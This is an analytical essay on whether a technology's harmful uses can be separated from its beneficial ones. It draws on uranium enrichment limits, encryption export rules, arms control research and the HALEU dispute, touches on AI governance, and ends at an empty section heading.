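# Can Harmful Uses of a Technology Be Separated from Beneficial Ones? Lessons from Nuclear, Chemical, Drug, Encryption and Pathogen Controls, and the Case of AI

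## What does it mean to separate a technology's harmful uses from its beneficial ones?

Separability is how far a rule can block a technology's harmful uses while leaving its beneficial uses intact. Most technologies that can do serious harm also have beneficial uses. Uranium enrichment makes fuel for power stations and material for bombs. Encryption protects bank payments and also hides criminals' messages. In arms control, a "dual-use" technology is one with both civilian and military applications. The term now covers lawful and harmful uses more widely, in fields such as pathogen research and artificial intelligence (AI). A rule aimed at a dual-use technology's harmful uses usually restricts some beneficial ones too, and the people who lose by it have good reason to resist or evade it. Separability varies greatly between technologies, as limits on uranium and on encryption show.

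Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, an isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few per cent of it and bombs need far more, so a rule can set a limit in between, such as the common 20 per cent limit, and inspectors can measure whether a plant has kept to it. In January 2023 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, found two sets of centrifuges at Iran's Fordo plant in an arrangement that Iran had not declared. Samples they took the next day contained particles enriched up to 83.7 per cent, according to PBS's *UN report says uranium particles enriched up to 83.7 percent found*, when Iran's known stockpile was enriched to no more than 60 per cent. Iran replied that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred, which offered a cause for the reading but did not dispute it.

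American export rules on encryption drew an equally precise line, with a much worse result. In the early 1990s a company could export most encryption products only if they used short keys, which an adversary could find by trying every possibility. Key length is at least as easy to measure as enrichment, but a short key weakens an honest user's protection exactly as much as a hostile one's. To comply with the rules, engineers built a weak "export mode" into SSL, the protocol that secured web connections, and the mode stayed in the software after the rules had gone. Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015) reported that an attacker between a browser and a website could trick both into using export mode, then break the key in about seven hours with some $100 of rented computing. About 12 per cent of popular sites appeared to be vulnerable, including the site of the US National Security Agency.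 Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, reported a related flaw that in 2015 exposed 8.4 per cent of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular domains.

### Markers and their errors

A rule's marker is the observable property that determines what the rule covers, such as enrichment level, key length, or the name of a chemical on a control list. The marker stands in for the harm the rule-maker cares about, but seldom matches it exactly. A rule can be over-inclusive, catching harmless uses, or under-inclusive, missing harmful ones.

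Both terms are familiar in legal theory. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, illustrates them with the minimum driving age of sixteen. The rule is meant to prevent irresponsible driving, but age is only a rough guide to that, so the rule bars some careful fifteen-year-olds from driving and allows some reckless adults to drive. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign has both faults too, because taken literally it excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear or a pig.

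Some courts have treated this kind of misfit as a reason to throw a rule out. In 1963 the Florida Supreme Court struck down a ban on possessing spearguns. It accepted that most uses of a speargun were unlawful, but held that an owner might have a lawful use and deserved the chance to show it. In *Regulation by generalization*, Schauer and Zeckhauser object that this reasoning would count against nearly all regulation, which also relies on imperfect markers. The law forbids driving through a red light, although some drivers who do so endanger nobody, and murder trials sometimes convict innocent people despite their demanding standard of proof. Schauer and Zeckhauser would judge a rule by how often each kind of error occurs and how much damage it does. That seems right, and it means a policymaker can at least try to estimate how separable a technology's harmful uses are.

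Vaynman and Volpe write in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, that "almost all technology is dual use to some degree." Artillery is used to control avalanches, for example, and a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites. Because the label "dual use" fits nearly every technology, it doesn't help much in predicting whether a restriction will work. It is more useful to ask how much the harmful and beneficial uses overlap at the point where the restriction would apply.

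### Where a rule can draw its line

There are many such points between a technology's raw inputs and the harm at the end:

- A material. Export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict chemicals from which a weapon-maker could produce a banned agent.
- An amount. Florida law treats anyone who holds more than 28 grams of cocaine as a trafficker, with no proof of a sale.
- A piece of equipment. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the specialised chips on which AI systems run.
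- A design. Commercial drones come with "geofences", virtual boundaries that make the drone stop and hover.
- A body of knowledge. A government can place a secrecy order on a patent.
- A user. A cloud-computing company can check its customers against the US Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to export restrictions.
- A purpose. Illinois makes it a distinct crime to possess cocaine with intent to sell it.
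- An act. US law punishes unauthorised access to a computer network, with up to ten years in prison.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) discusses most of these measures and argues that those that act earlier tend to be blunter. Whoever controls a material or a machine acts long before anyone has done harm and knows little about what the buyer will do with it, while a prosecutor who charges someone with breaking into a network knows much more. For that reason, societies mostly prefer to punish crimes rather than restrict the means to commit them. They make exceptions when waiting for the crime would be intolerable. Nobody has a good defence against a nuclear weapon once it has been launched, so states try to keep the material and equipment for making one out of reach.

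Purpose is what separates harmful users from harmless ones, but it is hard to base a rule on because nobody can observe it directly. Such rules tend to fall back on something observable, as the two cocaine laws show. Florida presumes trafficking from the quantity, while Illinois requires proof of intent in each case. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that an Illinois jury may infer the intent from the quantity, so in practice both states can end up relying on quantity, though only Florida publishes the threshold.

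### Four tests for a workable line

A marker is useful only if somebody can observe it, which takes access as well as instruments. The IAEA says its inspectors verified more than 400 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60 per cent a few days before Israeli air strikes began on 13 June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had still not let them back into the bombed sites by 19 November 2026. The uranium is still measurable in principle, but the inspectors cannot measure it without entering the sites.

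The marker also has to track harm. Uranium enrichment tracks it fairly well, since each step up brings the material closer to what a bomb needs, but encryption key length tracks it badly, because shops and spies want long keys for the same reason. A marker that tracks harm when it is adopted may stop doing so once people learn where the line is. Anderljung and Hazell draw a comparison with speed cameras, which lose much of their effect when drivers know their location, and with tax authorities, which don't disclose exactly how they detect fraud. Such secrecy conflicts with fairness to lawful users, who need to know where the line is to stay on the right side of it.

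A third test is whether those users can comply with the limit without much burden. Anyone who carries more than $10,000 in cash into or out of the United States must report it to customs. The rule exists because such travellers are more likely than others to be laundering money or trafficking drugs, though most of the people it inconveniences are presumably doing neither. They only have to file a report, whereas lawful foreign customers had to accept a weaker product under the encryption rules.

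The last test is whether crossing the line takes long enough for somebody to notice and respond. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "window of observation" for the time a state needs to turn a civilian capability into a military one. That window can be very short. Anderljung and Hazell recount how two researchers in 2021 changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it produced a list of over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical warfare agents. Making any of them would have taken chemicals, equipment and skill, and that slower stage gives a regulator more opportunity to intervene.

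These tests can pull against each other. Lowering a threshold buys more warning time, and it also pushes more lawful users over the line.

### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe divide the problem of observing weapons technologies into two parts. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. They judge it by four attributes.

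The first attribute is physical characteristics. A warship differs from a merchant vessel in size, shape and construction, whereas a biological agent with both peaceful and military uses may be microscopic. The second is the development pathway, the equipment and methods used to make the technology. If the civilian and military versions come off the same production line, a state can hide a weapons programme inside a commercial one. The third is the pattern of deployment, which can reveal a use that the hardware does not. In the 1970s, American and Soviet civilian rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while military missiles based on the same rocketry sat in underground silos at isolated ranges. The fourth is speed of conversion, which determines the length of the window just described. When these attributes conflict, Vaynman and Volpe weigh which matters most for the technology in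 question.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe assess it by the technology's range of uses and by its marginal cost, the cost of making and fielding one more unit. Aircraft have had many military and commercial roles for over a century, and commercial competition has made small drones so cheap that people keep finding new uses for them. Nuclear technology has enormous effects but few uses, which are expensive and usually confined to separate facilities.

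Low distinguishability forces an inspector to look harder, and high integration gives the inspected state more to lose from the inspection. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may also learn about its power systems, which interest competitors, and about the country's capacity to build military drones in a war. Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but a visit to one reveals little about a state's other forces, so governments can tolerate intrusive inspection. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies on both scales and found that arms control had the poorest record where distinguishability was low and integration was high.

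Integration also affects the third test, because a badly drawn restriction will affect more lawful users when more trades depend on the technology. A single rating of integration can hide how many lawful users are exposed. Chemical weapons belong to specialised military units with narrow missions, but the chemical industry that could supply them reaches into many sectors.

### Why rare misuse makes over-inclusion expensive

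Even a good marker can perform poorly when harmful users are few. Suppose 10,000 lawful users and 10 harmful ones apply to buy a piece of laboratory equipment, and the seller scores each application for warning signs. The seller can set a low cutoff score for refusal, which is stricter, or a high one.

| Setting | Harmful users stopped (of 10) | Lawful users stopped (of 10,000) | Lawful users stopped for each harmful one |
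|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |
| Loose | 5 | 100 | 20 |

The strict setting catches 90 per cent of the harmful users and wrongly refuses only 10 per cent of the lawful ones, but fewer than 1 per cent of the 1,009 people it refuses meant any harm. This is because misuse is rare. If there were 1,000 harmful applicants instead of 10, the same setting would stop 900 of them and refuse 1,000 lawful users, or close to one lawful user for each harmful one.

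Whether either setting is worth having depends on how much harm a misuse does compared with the good a lawful use does. Anderljung and Hazell propose multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the ratio of misuses to lawful uses, multiplied by the ratio of a misuse's average harm to a lawful use's average benefit. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses that a rule catches divided by the share of lawful uses it catches, multiplied by the ratio of the rule's average effect on misuses to its average effect on lawful uses. (Their verbal definition inverts this second ratio, but their formula and the rest of their argument require the version given here.) If refusal stops a use completely, targetedness is 90/10, or 9, at the strict setting and 50/1, or 50, at the loose one. A rule prevents more harm than it loses in benefit when the product of the two ratios exceeds 1. With one misuse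 for every thousand lawful uses, this happens when a misuse does more than about 111 times as much harm as a lawful use does good at the strict setting, and more than 20 times as much at the loose one.

Moving from the loose setting to the strict one stops four more harmful users and 900 more lawful ones, so it is worthwhile only if one misuse outweighs 225 lawful uses. At a ratio of 150, the strict setting is better than no rule but worse than the loose one. The loose setting may be the strictest anyone could justify for a burglary tool, but one misuse of a pathogen that might kill thousands would easily outweigh 225 lawful uses.

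The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) has a similar calculation for lie detectors, assuming a test more accurate than any polygraph is likely to be in the field. Among 10,000 employees of whom 10 are spies, a strict setting flags 8 spies and 1,598 innocent people. A middle setting flags 5 spies and 340 innocent people, and a lenient one flags 2 spies and 39 innocent people. If the same test is given at its strict setting to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, it flags 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones. The National Research Council explains that changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and that only a more accurate test can reduce both. Regulators of technology face the same trade-off. They can choose how strict to be with a given marker, but they need a better marker to reduce both kinds of error,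 and some technologies may not have one.

A control can also do less harm to lawful users if it sends the people it flags to a second check instead of refusing them. Suppose the strict setting does this, the second check still stops all nine harmful users, and the delay loses each lawful user 1 per cent of the benefit. The break-even ratio then falls from 111 to just over 1, leaving aside the cost of running the check. Customs reports on cash work somewhat like this. But somebody has to examine 1,009 people to find nine, and the second check needs its own marker that separates the two groups better than the first one did.

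## Are separable technologies controlled more successfully?

Separable technologies have mostly been controlled more successfully in the history of arms control. The broadest evidence is Vaynman and Volpe's study of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Every technology they rate as easy to tell from its civilian counterpart has come under at least some agreement, compared with about a third of those they rate as hard to tell apart. The study measures whether states reached an agreement and how they planned to check compliance, not whether the agreement worked. For instance, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 counts as an agreement, although the Soviet Union violated it.

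One explanation is that a treaty needs more inspection when harmful and beneficial uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, and that each inspection reveals more when the technology is widely used. Inspectors may learn the weaknesses of other weapons that rely on the same technology, and they tend to see other equipment nearby.

After the First World War, Germany had to accept inspections no matter what they revealed. Vaynman and Volpe describe how Allied inspectors tried to stop arms production in a country with some 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and civilian goods. The inspectors were told to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery for making weapons, but many machines could do both jobs, and the firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under the guise of railway work. The Allies resorted to repeated surprise visits, which a country that had not recently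 lost a war would have been much less likely to allow.

### Four zones and 29 episodes

Combining the two attributes gives four zones. In the "permissive zone", states need little inspection and would lose little by allowing it. Under a "detection constraint", they need intrusive inspection but can usually tolerate it. Under a "disclosure constraint", inspection would reveal too much, but states can often do without it. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, had no inspections, because heavy guns, armour and engines made warships easy for intelligence services to recognise. In the "dead zone", states need intrusive inspection but cannot tolerate it.

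To test this, Vaynman and Volpe wrote a case history of each technology and scored it high or low on each attribute. They split five of the technologies into two periods each because their scores changed, which made 29 episodes in total. They judged whether the outcome of each episode, including the negotiations and any inspection terms, matched the theory's prediction for its zone. They found strong support for the theory in 23 episodes and moderate support in one, and rated the other five neutral.

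| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | 16 | 16 (3 imposed on defeated powers) | Warships |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| Dead zone | Low | High | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons |

Agreements correlate much more closely with distinguishability than with integration. All 18 episodes with high distinguishability had an agreement, compared with 4 of the 11 with low distinguishability. Integration seems to affect how states verify an agreement more than whether they reach one.

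These counts make the record look stronger than it is. A narrow agreement can count for a whole category of weapons, as the 1999 treaty banning anti-personnel mines does for conventional explosives. Some agreements are also counted more than once, because the Korean Armistice and the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel each limited several kinds of weapon, so eighteen agreements in the table represent fewer than 18 separate decisions to cooperate.

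### Missiles and satellites

Long-range rockets and satellites each changed zones around 1970, and their histories are better evidence than the totals. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. A limit on missiles would achieve little if space rockets could replace them, so the American plan covered space rockets too. To prevent either side from stockpiling boosters for conversion into missiles, each would declare its booster factories, explain what each booster was for, announce every launch and let observers see the vehicle beforehand. The Soviet Union refused the inspections and the talks failed. American officials had privately concluded that inspection of such factories was not in their own interest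 either.

By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles had diverged. Launchers had become larger, and crews still filled them with liquid fuel on open pads at well-known sites. Missiles had moved into hardened silos and increasingly used solid fuel, which let crews fire them at short notice. In a 1971 intelligence estimate, American analysts could easily distinguish the two. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers agreed to limits on missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

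Spy satellites had also improved, and the Soviet Union had caught up in the arms race. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate attributed the change to differences between the rockets, not to better surveillance. That is only partly convincing, because seeing the silos still required good satellites. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that Soviet leaders in the 1960s had a reason to avoid a freeze whatever the rockets looked like, because they were behind and expected to draw level. The separation of the two rockets probably made agreement easier, but it is hard to say by how much.

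The harmful uses of satellites became harder to separate from the beneficial ones over time. In the 1960s a satellite's orbit and radio signals often revealed its job. Early spy satellites, for example, usually flew over the poles so that the whole Earth turned beneath them. In 1967 the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials were willing to rely on their own intelligence to check compliance. In the 1970s spacecraft became more manoeuvrable and took on more jobs. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces began to rely on satellites for surveillance and precision strikes, and businesses used them for shipping and surveying.

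Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted it was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might expose sensitive information about American space systems.

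Poor relations between the superpowers cannot easily explain these failures. The two governments signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979, while their anti-satellite talks were stalling, and agreed to intrusive missile inspections in 1987, while another round of anti-satellite talks was failing. Military value is a more serious rival explanation. The superpowers gave up little under the Outer Space Treaty, since a missile could deliver a nuclear warhead more cheaply and effectively than a bomb in orbit. By the 1980s satellites had become useful enough in war to be worth attacking, so a ban on anti-satellite weapons would have meant giving up more.

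### The nuclear surprise

Vaynman and Volpe rate the distinguishability of nuclear technology as low, even though enrichment is easy to measure. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a civilian programme overlaps with a military one until a state starts to build the weapon itself. A state that has accumulated enough material can also convert its civilian programme quickly. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1963 that the plutonium route to a bomb was, in its early stages, "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program."

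On this account, controls were possible because nuclear technology is niche, so an inspection reveals little about a state's other forces. A senior American official noted in 1967 that outsiders could often find a nuclear plant but usually couldn't tell what happened inside without an inspection. West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider security objection. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

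Nuclear controls therefore needed more than a measurable marker. Enrichment level is most useful to inspectors who can enter the plant and take samples, and states grant that access partly because they have little else there to keep secret. The controls still had gaps. India used plutonium from an ostensibly civilian reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, and the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme in the early 1990s led the IAEA to seek stronger inspection powers.

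### Problems with the scoring

Chemical weapons and post-1953 biological weapons have the same scores: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons under the detection constraint and biological weapons in the dead zone. Each placement fits the outcome, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention has none.

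Vaynman and Volpe say in their appendix that they examined the treaty debates to see whether military or commercial concerns weighed more. Chemical companies were used to government inspectors, and by the 1990s their technology was mature enough that an inspection would reveal few secrets useful to competitors. Governments persuaded them to accept the treaty. Biotechnology companies had new research to protect and strongly opposed inspections.

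This is a plausible account of why the two treaties differ, but it weakens the test. Vaynman and Volpe used the negotiations to choose the zone, then counted their result as support for the theory. The choice matters because there are so few cases. If chemical weapons were placed in the dead zone, states would have reached agreements in 2 of 6 episodes there and 2 of 5 in the detection-constraint zone, so integration would seem to make almost no difference. If biological weapons were moved to the detection-constraint zone instead, the figures would be 0 of 4 and 4 of 7, and integration would look very important. A fairer test would score how many secrets an industry has left to protect before looking at the treaty.

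The dates also fit this argument poorly. States negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1971, before the 1973 advances that Vaynman and Volpe say greatly widened the uses of biotechnology. They report that the drafters already saw how widely inspectors would have to look, but that the treaty omitted verification because the Soviet Union would have found inspections too intrusive. Commercial opposition fits the later, failed attempts to add inspections better than the original omission. But Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI governance, also blames those failures on ordinary politics, including disputes over biodefence and export controls.

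A broader weakness is that Vaynman and Volpe developed the theory, scored the technologies and judged the outcomes themselves. Their written codebook makes their reasoning easier to check, but someone who knows that talks on cyber weapons failed may be more likely to rate those weapons as indistinguishable. Scores from people who did not know the outcomes would be more persuasive. Some judgments also seem inconsistent. Vaynman and Volpe treat the lack of an agreement on early firearms as neutral evidence, because other factors made arms control unattractive, but they count the lack of one on motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although their results table lists no attempt to negotiate one.

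### What the study leaves out

Vaynman and Volpe exclude any technology that cannot be a weapon or carry one. This rules out components such as semiconductors, enabling technologies such as electricity, support technologies such as cryptography, and manufacturing methods. They scored 12 examples of excluded technologies and rated 10 as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No international agreements limit these technologies, so including them would have made the theory look better. Vaynman and Volpe left them out because states had little reason to want limits, so the lack of a treaty would be weak evidence for the theory.

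That was a careful choice, but it leaves the study with little direct evidence on some of the hardest control problems. Governments have restricted cryptography and advanced chips through their own export rules, without an arms control treaty. The study's forecast that AI will fall into the dead zone also goes beyond the cases it tested, because Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology.

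They also set aside power and military value by assuming "all else being equal", but all else is rarely equal in real cases. Defeated countries accepted three of the agreements because they had no choice. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention after deciding to end its own programme and concluding that such weapons had little military use. Neither the convention nor the Outer Space Treaty had inspections, and American officials thought that cheating on either would bring few benefits. States may find it easy to give up weapons they don't much want, even if those weapons are very hard to distinguish.

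Evidence on inspections is particularly limited. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Any general claim about which technologies states will open to inspectors therefore relies heavily on nuclear history.

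### Later uses of the framework

How much inspection a treaty needs is partly a political choice. Daley gives the example of the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and no measurement could settle how much of that doubt a government should accept. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether they could verify a ban, even when the technology was the same and its uses were equally hard to tell apart. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

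Daley also questions whether better monitoring always helps. Vaynman and Volpe hold monitoring ability constant in their theory, but Daley argues that better analysis lets inspectors both detect more cheating and infer more secrets from the same data, so the inspected state may offer less in response. For example, a large AI data centre is easy to find, but records of how it was used could also reveal how a company trains its models or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power.

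*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) changes the framework in a different way. It studies foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and assesses distinguishability separately for their inputs, their capabilities, the systems built on them and the deployment of those systems. Among the inputs, data and algorithms give very little indication of whether a project is military, and computing power gives somewhat more. Separate assessments seem better than one score for a whole technology because, as Hickey points out, states may cooperate in tracking the material for nuclear weapons while they compete over deploying the weapons.

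## Does the 20 per cent uranium enrichment limit mark a real boundary?

Inspectors can measure enrichment precisely, but that does not determine where the limit should be. The usual limit of 20 per cent uranium-235 dates from 1954, when an American official weighed the risk of helping other countries build a bomb against the drawbacks of running research reactors on less enriched fuel.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a smaller stream with more uranium-235 and a larger stream, called tails, with less. Most power reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so natural uranium will not work in these reactors, but fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent will run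 for a year or more. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) explain that such fuel cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, so it would have to be enriched further for use in a weapon.

Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20 per cent or more. Weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 per cent. High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is the upper part of the LEU range, from 10 to just under 20 per cent. Some sources, including *How robust is HALEU from a nonproliferation perspective?* (Prasad, 2024), start HALEU at 5 per cent, but the argument over its weapons potential concerns uranium enriched above 10 per cent.

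### A compromise made for research reactors

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share uranium and other nuclear materials for peaceful purposes, a plan known as Atoms for Peace. The United States wanted to export research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes, partly because it hoped sales of power reactors would follow. A government directive of August 1954 required the fuel to be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially decided where weapons grade began. Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a threshold in a memorandum that year. Brown and Glaser traced the 20 per cent limit to this memorandum in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (2016).

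Hafstad proposed treating uranium enriched up to 10 per cent as safe in any amount, based on information from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. He thought a weapon was possible in theory with uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, though it would "require the utmost ingenuity". He was willing to export this material only if each country's total holding stayed under a cap that fell as enrichment rose.

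Hafstad could have set the limit at 10 per cent, but reactors would have performed worse. American research reactors ran on fuel enriched to about 93 per cent. A reactor using 20 per cent fuel would need only about 20 to 25 per cent more uranium-235, and Hafstad did not expect it to be much more expensive or much less useful. Brown and Glaser conclude that he accepted 20 per cent to preserve the reactors' performance and relied on the cap to contain the extra risk.

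The cap did not last. Hafstad had assumed that most customers would want very low-power reactors and many of these could use fuel enriched to 10 per cent or less. But American companies sold several much more powerful models, and many buyers wanted the full 20 per cent. Even one of these reactors could strain a country's allowance once it needed refuelling, and countries such as Germany and Japan were building more than one facility. In 1958 the United States abandoned the 20 per cent limit too and began exporting weapon-grade fuel. By 1978 it had exported almost 18 tons of HEU for research reactors.

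India's nuclear test in 1974 renewed governments' worries about proliferation. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials article *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, governments revived the 20 per cent limit for new reactor exports, and later programmes converted many older reactors to LEU. They never restored the cap on amounts. In 1980 an international study led by the IAEA called 20 per cent "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use. This claim was much stronger than Hafstad's, because he had accepted 20 per cent only in limited amounts.

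American security rules also dropped the limit on amounts. Kemp and colleagues report that the Atomic Energy Commission, after a study in the mid-1960s, exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20 per cent from its rules for domestic users. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), adopted the same threshold in 1979. The technical reasons are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that HALEU seemed unimportant because only a few research reactors used it, and because industry advisers expected future reactors to run on plutonium, a much more attractive bomb material. If so, the exemption made sense because HALEU was scarce, and that reason would no longer apply if HALEU became a common fuel.

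### Most of the work comes early

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent is already done by the time it reaches the 20 per cent limit. Engineers measure this work in separative work. They assign each batch of uranium a value based on its mass and mix of isotopes, then subtract the value of the uranium fed into the plant from the combined value of the product and the tails.

The table shows the enrichment work needed for each kilogram of uranium-235 in the product, compared with the work needed to reach 90 per cent. The figures come from the standard formula, assuming natural uranium feed containing 0.711 per cent uranium-235 and tails containing 0.3 per cent.

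| Enrichment (per cent) | Uranium-238 atoms for each uranium-235 atom | Share of the work to reach 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (natural) | 140 | 0% |
| 5 | 19 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 81% |
| 20 | 4 | 89% |
| 60 | 0.7 | 97% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 100% |

The middle column shows roughly why. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and a plant must remove about 120 of those uranium-238 atoms to make 5 per cent fuel. Going from 5 to 20 per cent removes only 15 more, and going from 20 to 90 per cent removes about four. The work needed per percentage point therefore falls steeply as enrichment rises. On average, a percentage point gained on the way to 5 per cent takes more than 180 times as much work as one gained between 60 and 90 per cent.

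The exact shares depend on assumptions such as how much uranium-235 is left in the plant's tails. If the tails contain only 0.2 per cent uranium-235, the share of the work done by the time the uranium reaches 5 per cent enrichment rises from 67 to 70 per cent, and the share done by 20 per cent enrichment rises from 89 to 91 per cent.

Suppose a plant would need a year to produce a given quantity of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium. With enough starting material, it could produce the same quantity in about four months from 5 per cent fuel, between five and six weeks from 20 per cent uranium, and about nine days from 60 per cent uranium, the level of Iran's most enriched known stockpile. These times exclude any delay from rearranging the equipment, so they are only a guide to how quickly the warning time shrinks.

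The work still needed to reach weapon grade falls smoothly as enrichment passes 20 per cent. Fuel at 19.75 per cent, legally low-enriched uranium, is almost exactly as close to weapon grade as uranium at 20 per cent, which is legally highly enriched. A limit anywhere in this range can still preserve some warning time, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer 20 to 18 or 22.

### The dispute over HALEU

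The calculation assumes that anyone who wants a weapon will enrich the uranium further. Kemp and colleagues warned in *Science* in June 2024 that some HALEU may be usable in a weapon without further enrichment. They estimated that uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could make a practical weapon. They argued that many experts had come to treat the legal definition of HEU as a technical boundary, although the original Los Alamos work had put the boundary lower.

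New reactor designs have made this more pressing. Most proposed advanced reactors would use HALEU, according to the National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023). HALEU lets a reactor be smaller or run longer before refuelling, and some of the smallest designs would not start without it. Kemp and colleagues say that most designers favour 19.75 per cent because more uranium-235 nearly always makes a reactor easier to design, but fuel enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as HEU. A power reactor may hold far more HALEU than a research reactor, possibly enough for a weapon. Kemp and colleagues warn that if many countries could make and hold such fuel, some of them might be only days from a bomb.

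Kemp and colleagues called for a new study by experts from the American weapons laboratories and an independent review of its findings. In the meantime, they considered a limit of 10 to 12 per cent for power reactor fuel a reasonable balance of risks and benefits. They wanted stronger guarding for any amount large enough to pose a risk if reactors continued to use higher enrichments. American and international standards currently put HALEU in Category II at most, where the aim is to detect a theft early. Kemp and colleagues would move it to Category I to prevent theft.

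Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, replied that this estimate relied on a formula designed for very different material. They noted that the same formula would predict a large explosion from uranium enriched to only 6 per cent, a level that Kemp and colleagues themselves consider impractical for a weapon. They therefore argued that the formula cannot be used to judge whether a HALEU weapon is practical.

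The two sides also draw different conclusions from the 1984 congressional testimony of J. Carson Mark, who had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Kemp and colleagues cite him as confirming that uranium is usable in weapons down to 10 per cent enrichment. Cosgrove and Read quote more of the testimony, in which Mark said one could imagine such a weapon "on paper" but the penalties were "quite tremendous". He also warned against "blind black and white categorisation" and was willing to consider 50 per cent fuel for research reactors.

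Outsiders cannot settle this part of the dispute, because the best evidence is classified. Mark's full testimony suggests that a HALEU weapon would be very difficult to build, but not that no government could build one. Cosgrove and Read note that, as far as they know, no weapons laboratory has tested such a device. The lack of tests is weak evidence that it wouldn't work, since countries with weapon-grade uranium have little reason to try anything harder.

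Cosgrove and Read have the better case on costs. Kemp and colleagues wrote that a threshold of 10 to 12 per cent would let many reactor designs proceed with "only modest economic consequences". They cited the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors, which are among the smallest reactors proposed. Cosgrove and Read argue that those findings do not apply to other designs, and they describe two groups that a lower limit would hurt.

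One group is high-temperature reactors that use tiny coated spheres of fuel, which can survive extreme heat in an accident. These reactors lose neutrons because of their fuel and the shape of their core, and higher enrichment makes up for the loss. The larger ones could probably run on uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent, but the smaller ones would not be viable at that level. The other group is fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down and need enrichment above 12 per cent if they run on uranium. Under a lower limit, developers would have to give up on them or fuel them with plutonium, and using plutonium might well increase the risk that the limit was meant to reduce.

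Both sides want a review by people with access to the classified evidence. Cosgrove and Read object to assuming in advance that the review should lead to a lower limit, and would rather weigh HALEU's risks against its benefits. They point out that governments already tolerate a similar risk from the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, because removing that risk would probably mean giving up uranium-based nuclear power. The comparison is fair, but the plutonium risk already exists, whereas governments can still limit the risk from HALEU before many reactors depend on it.

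### Regulation in 2026

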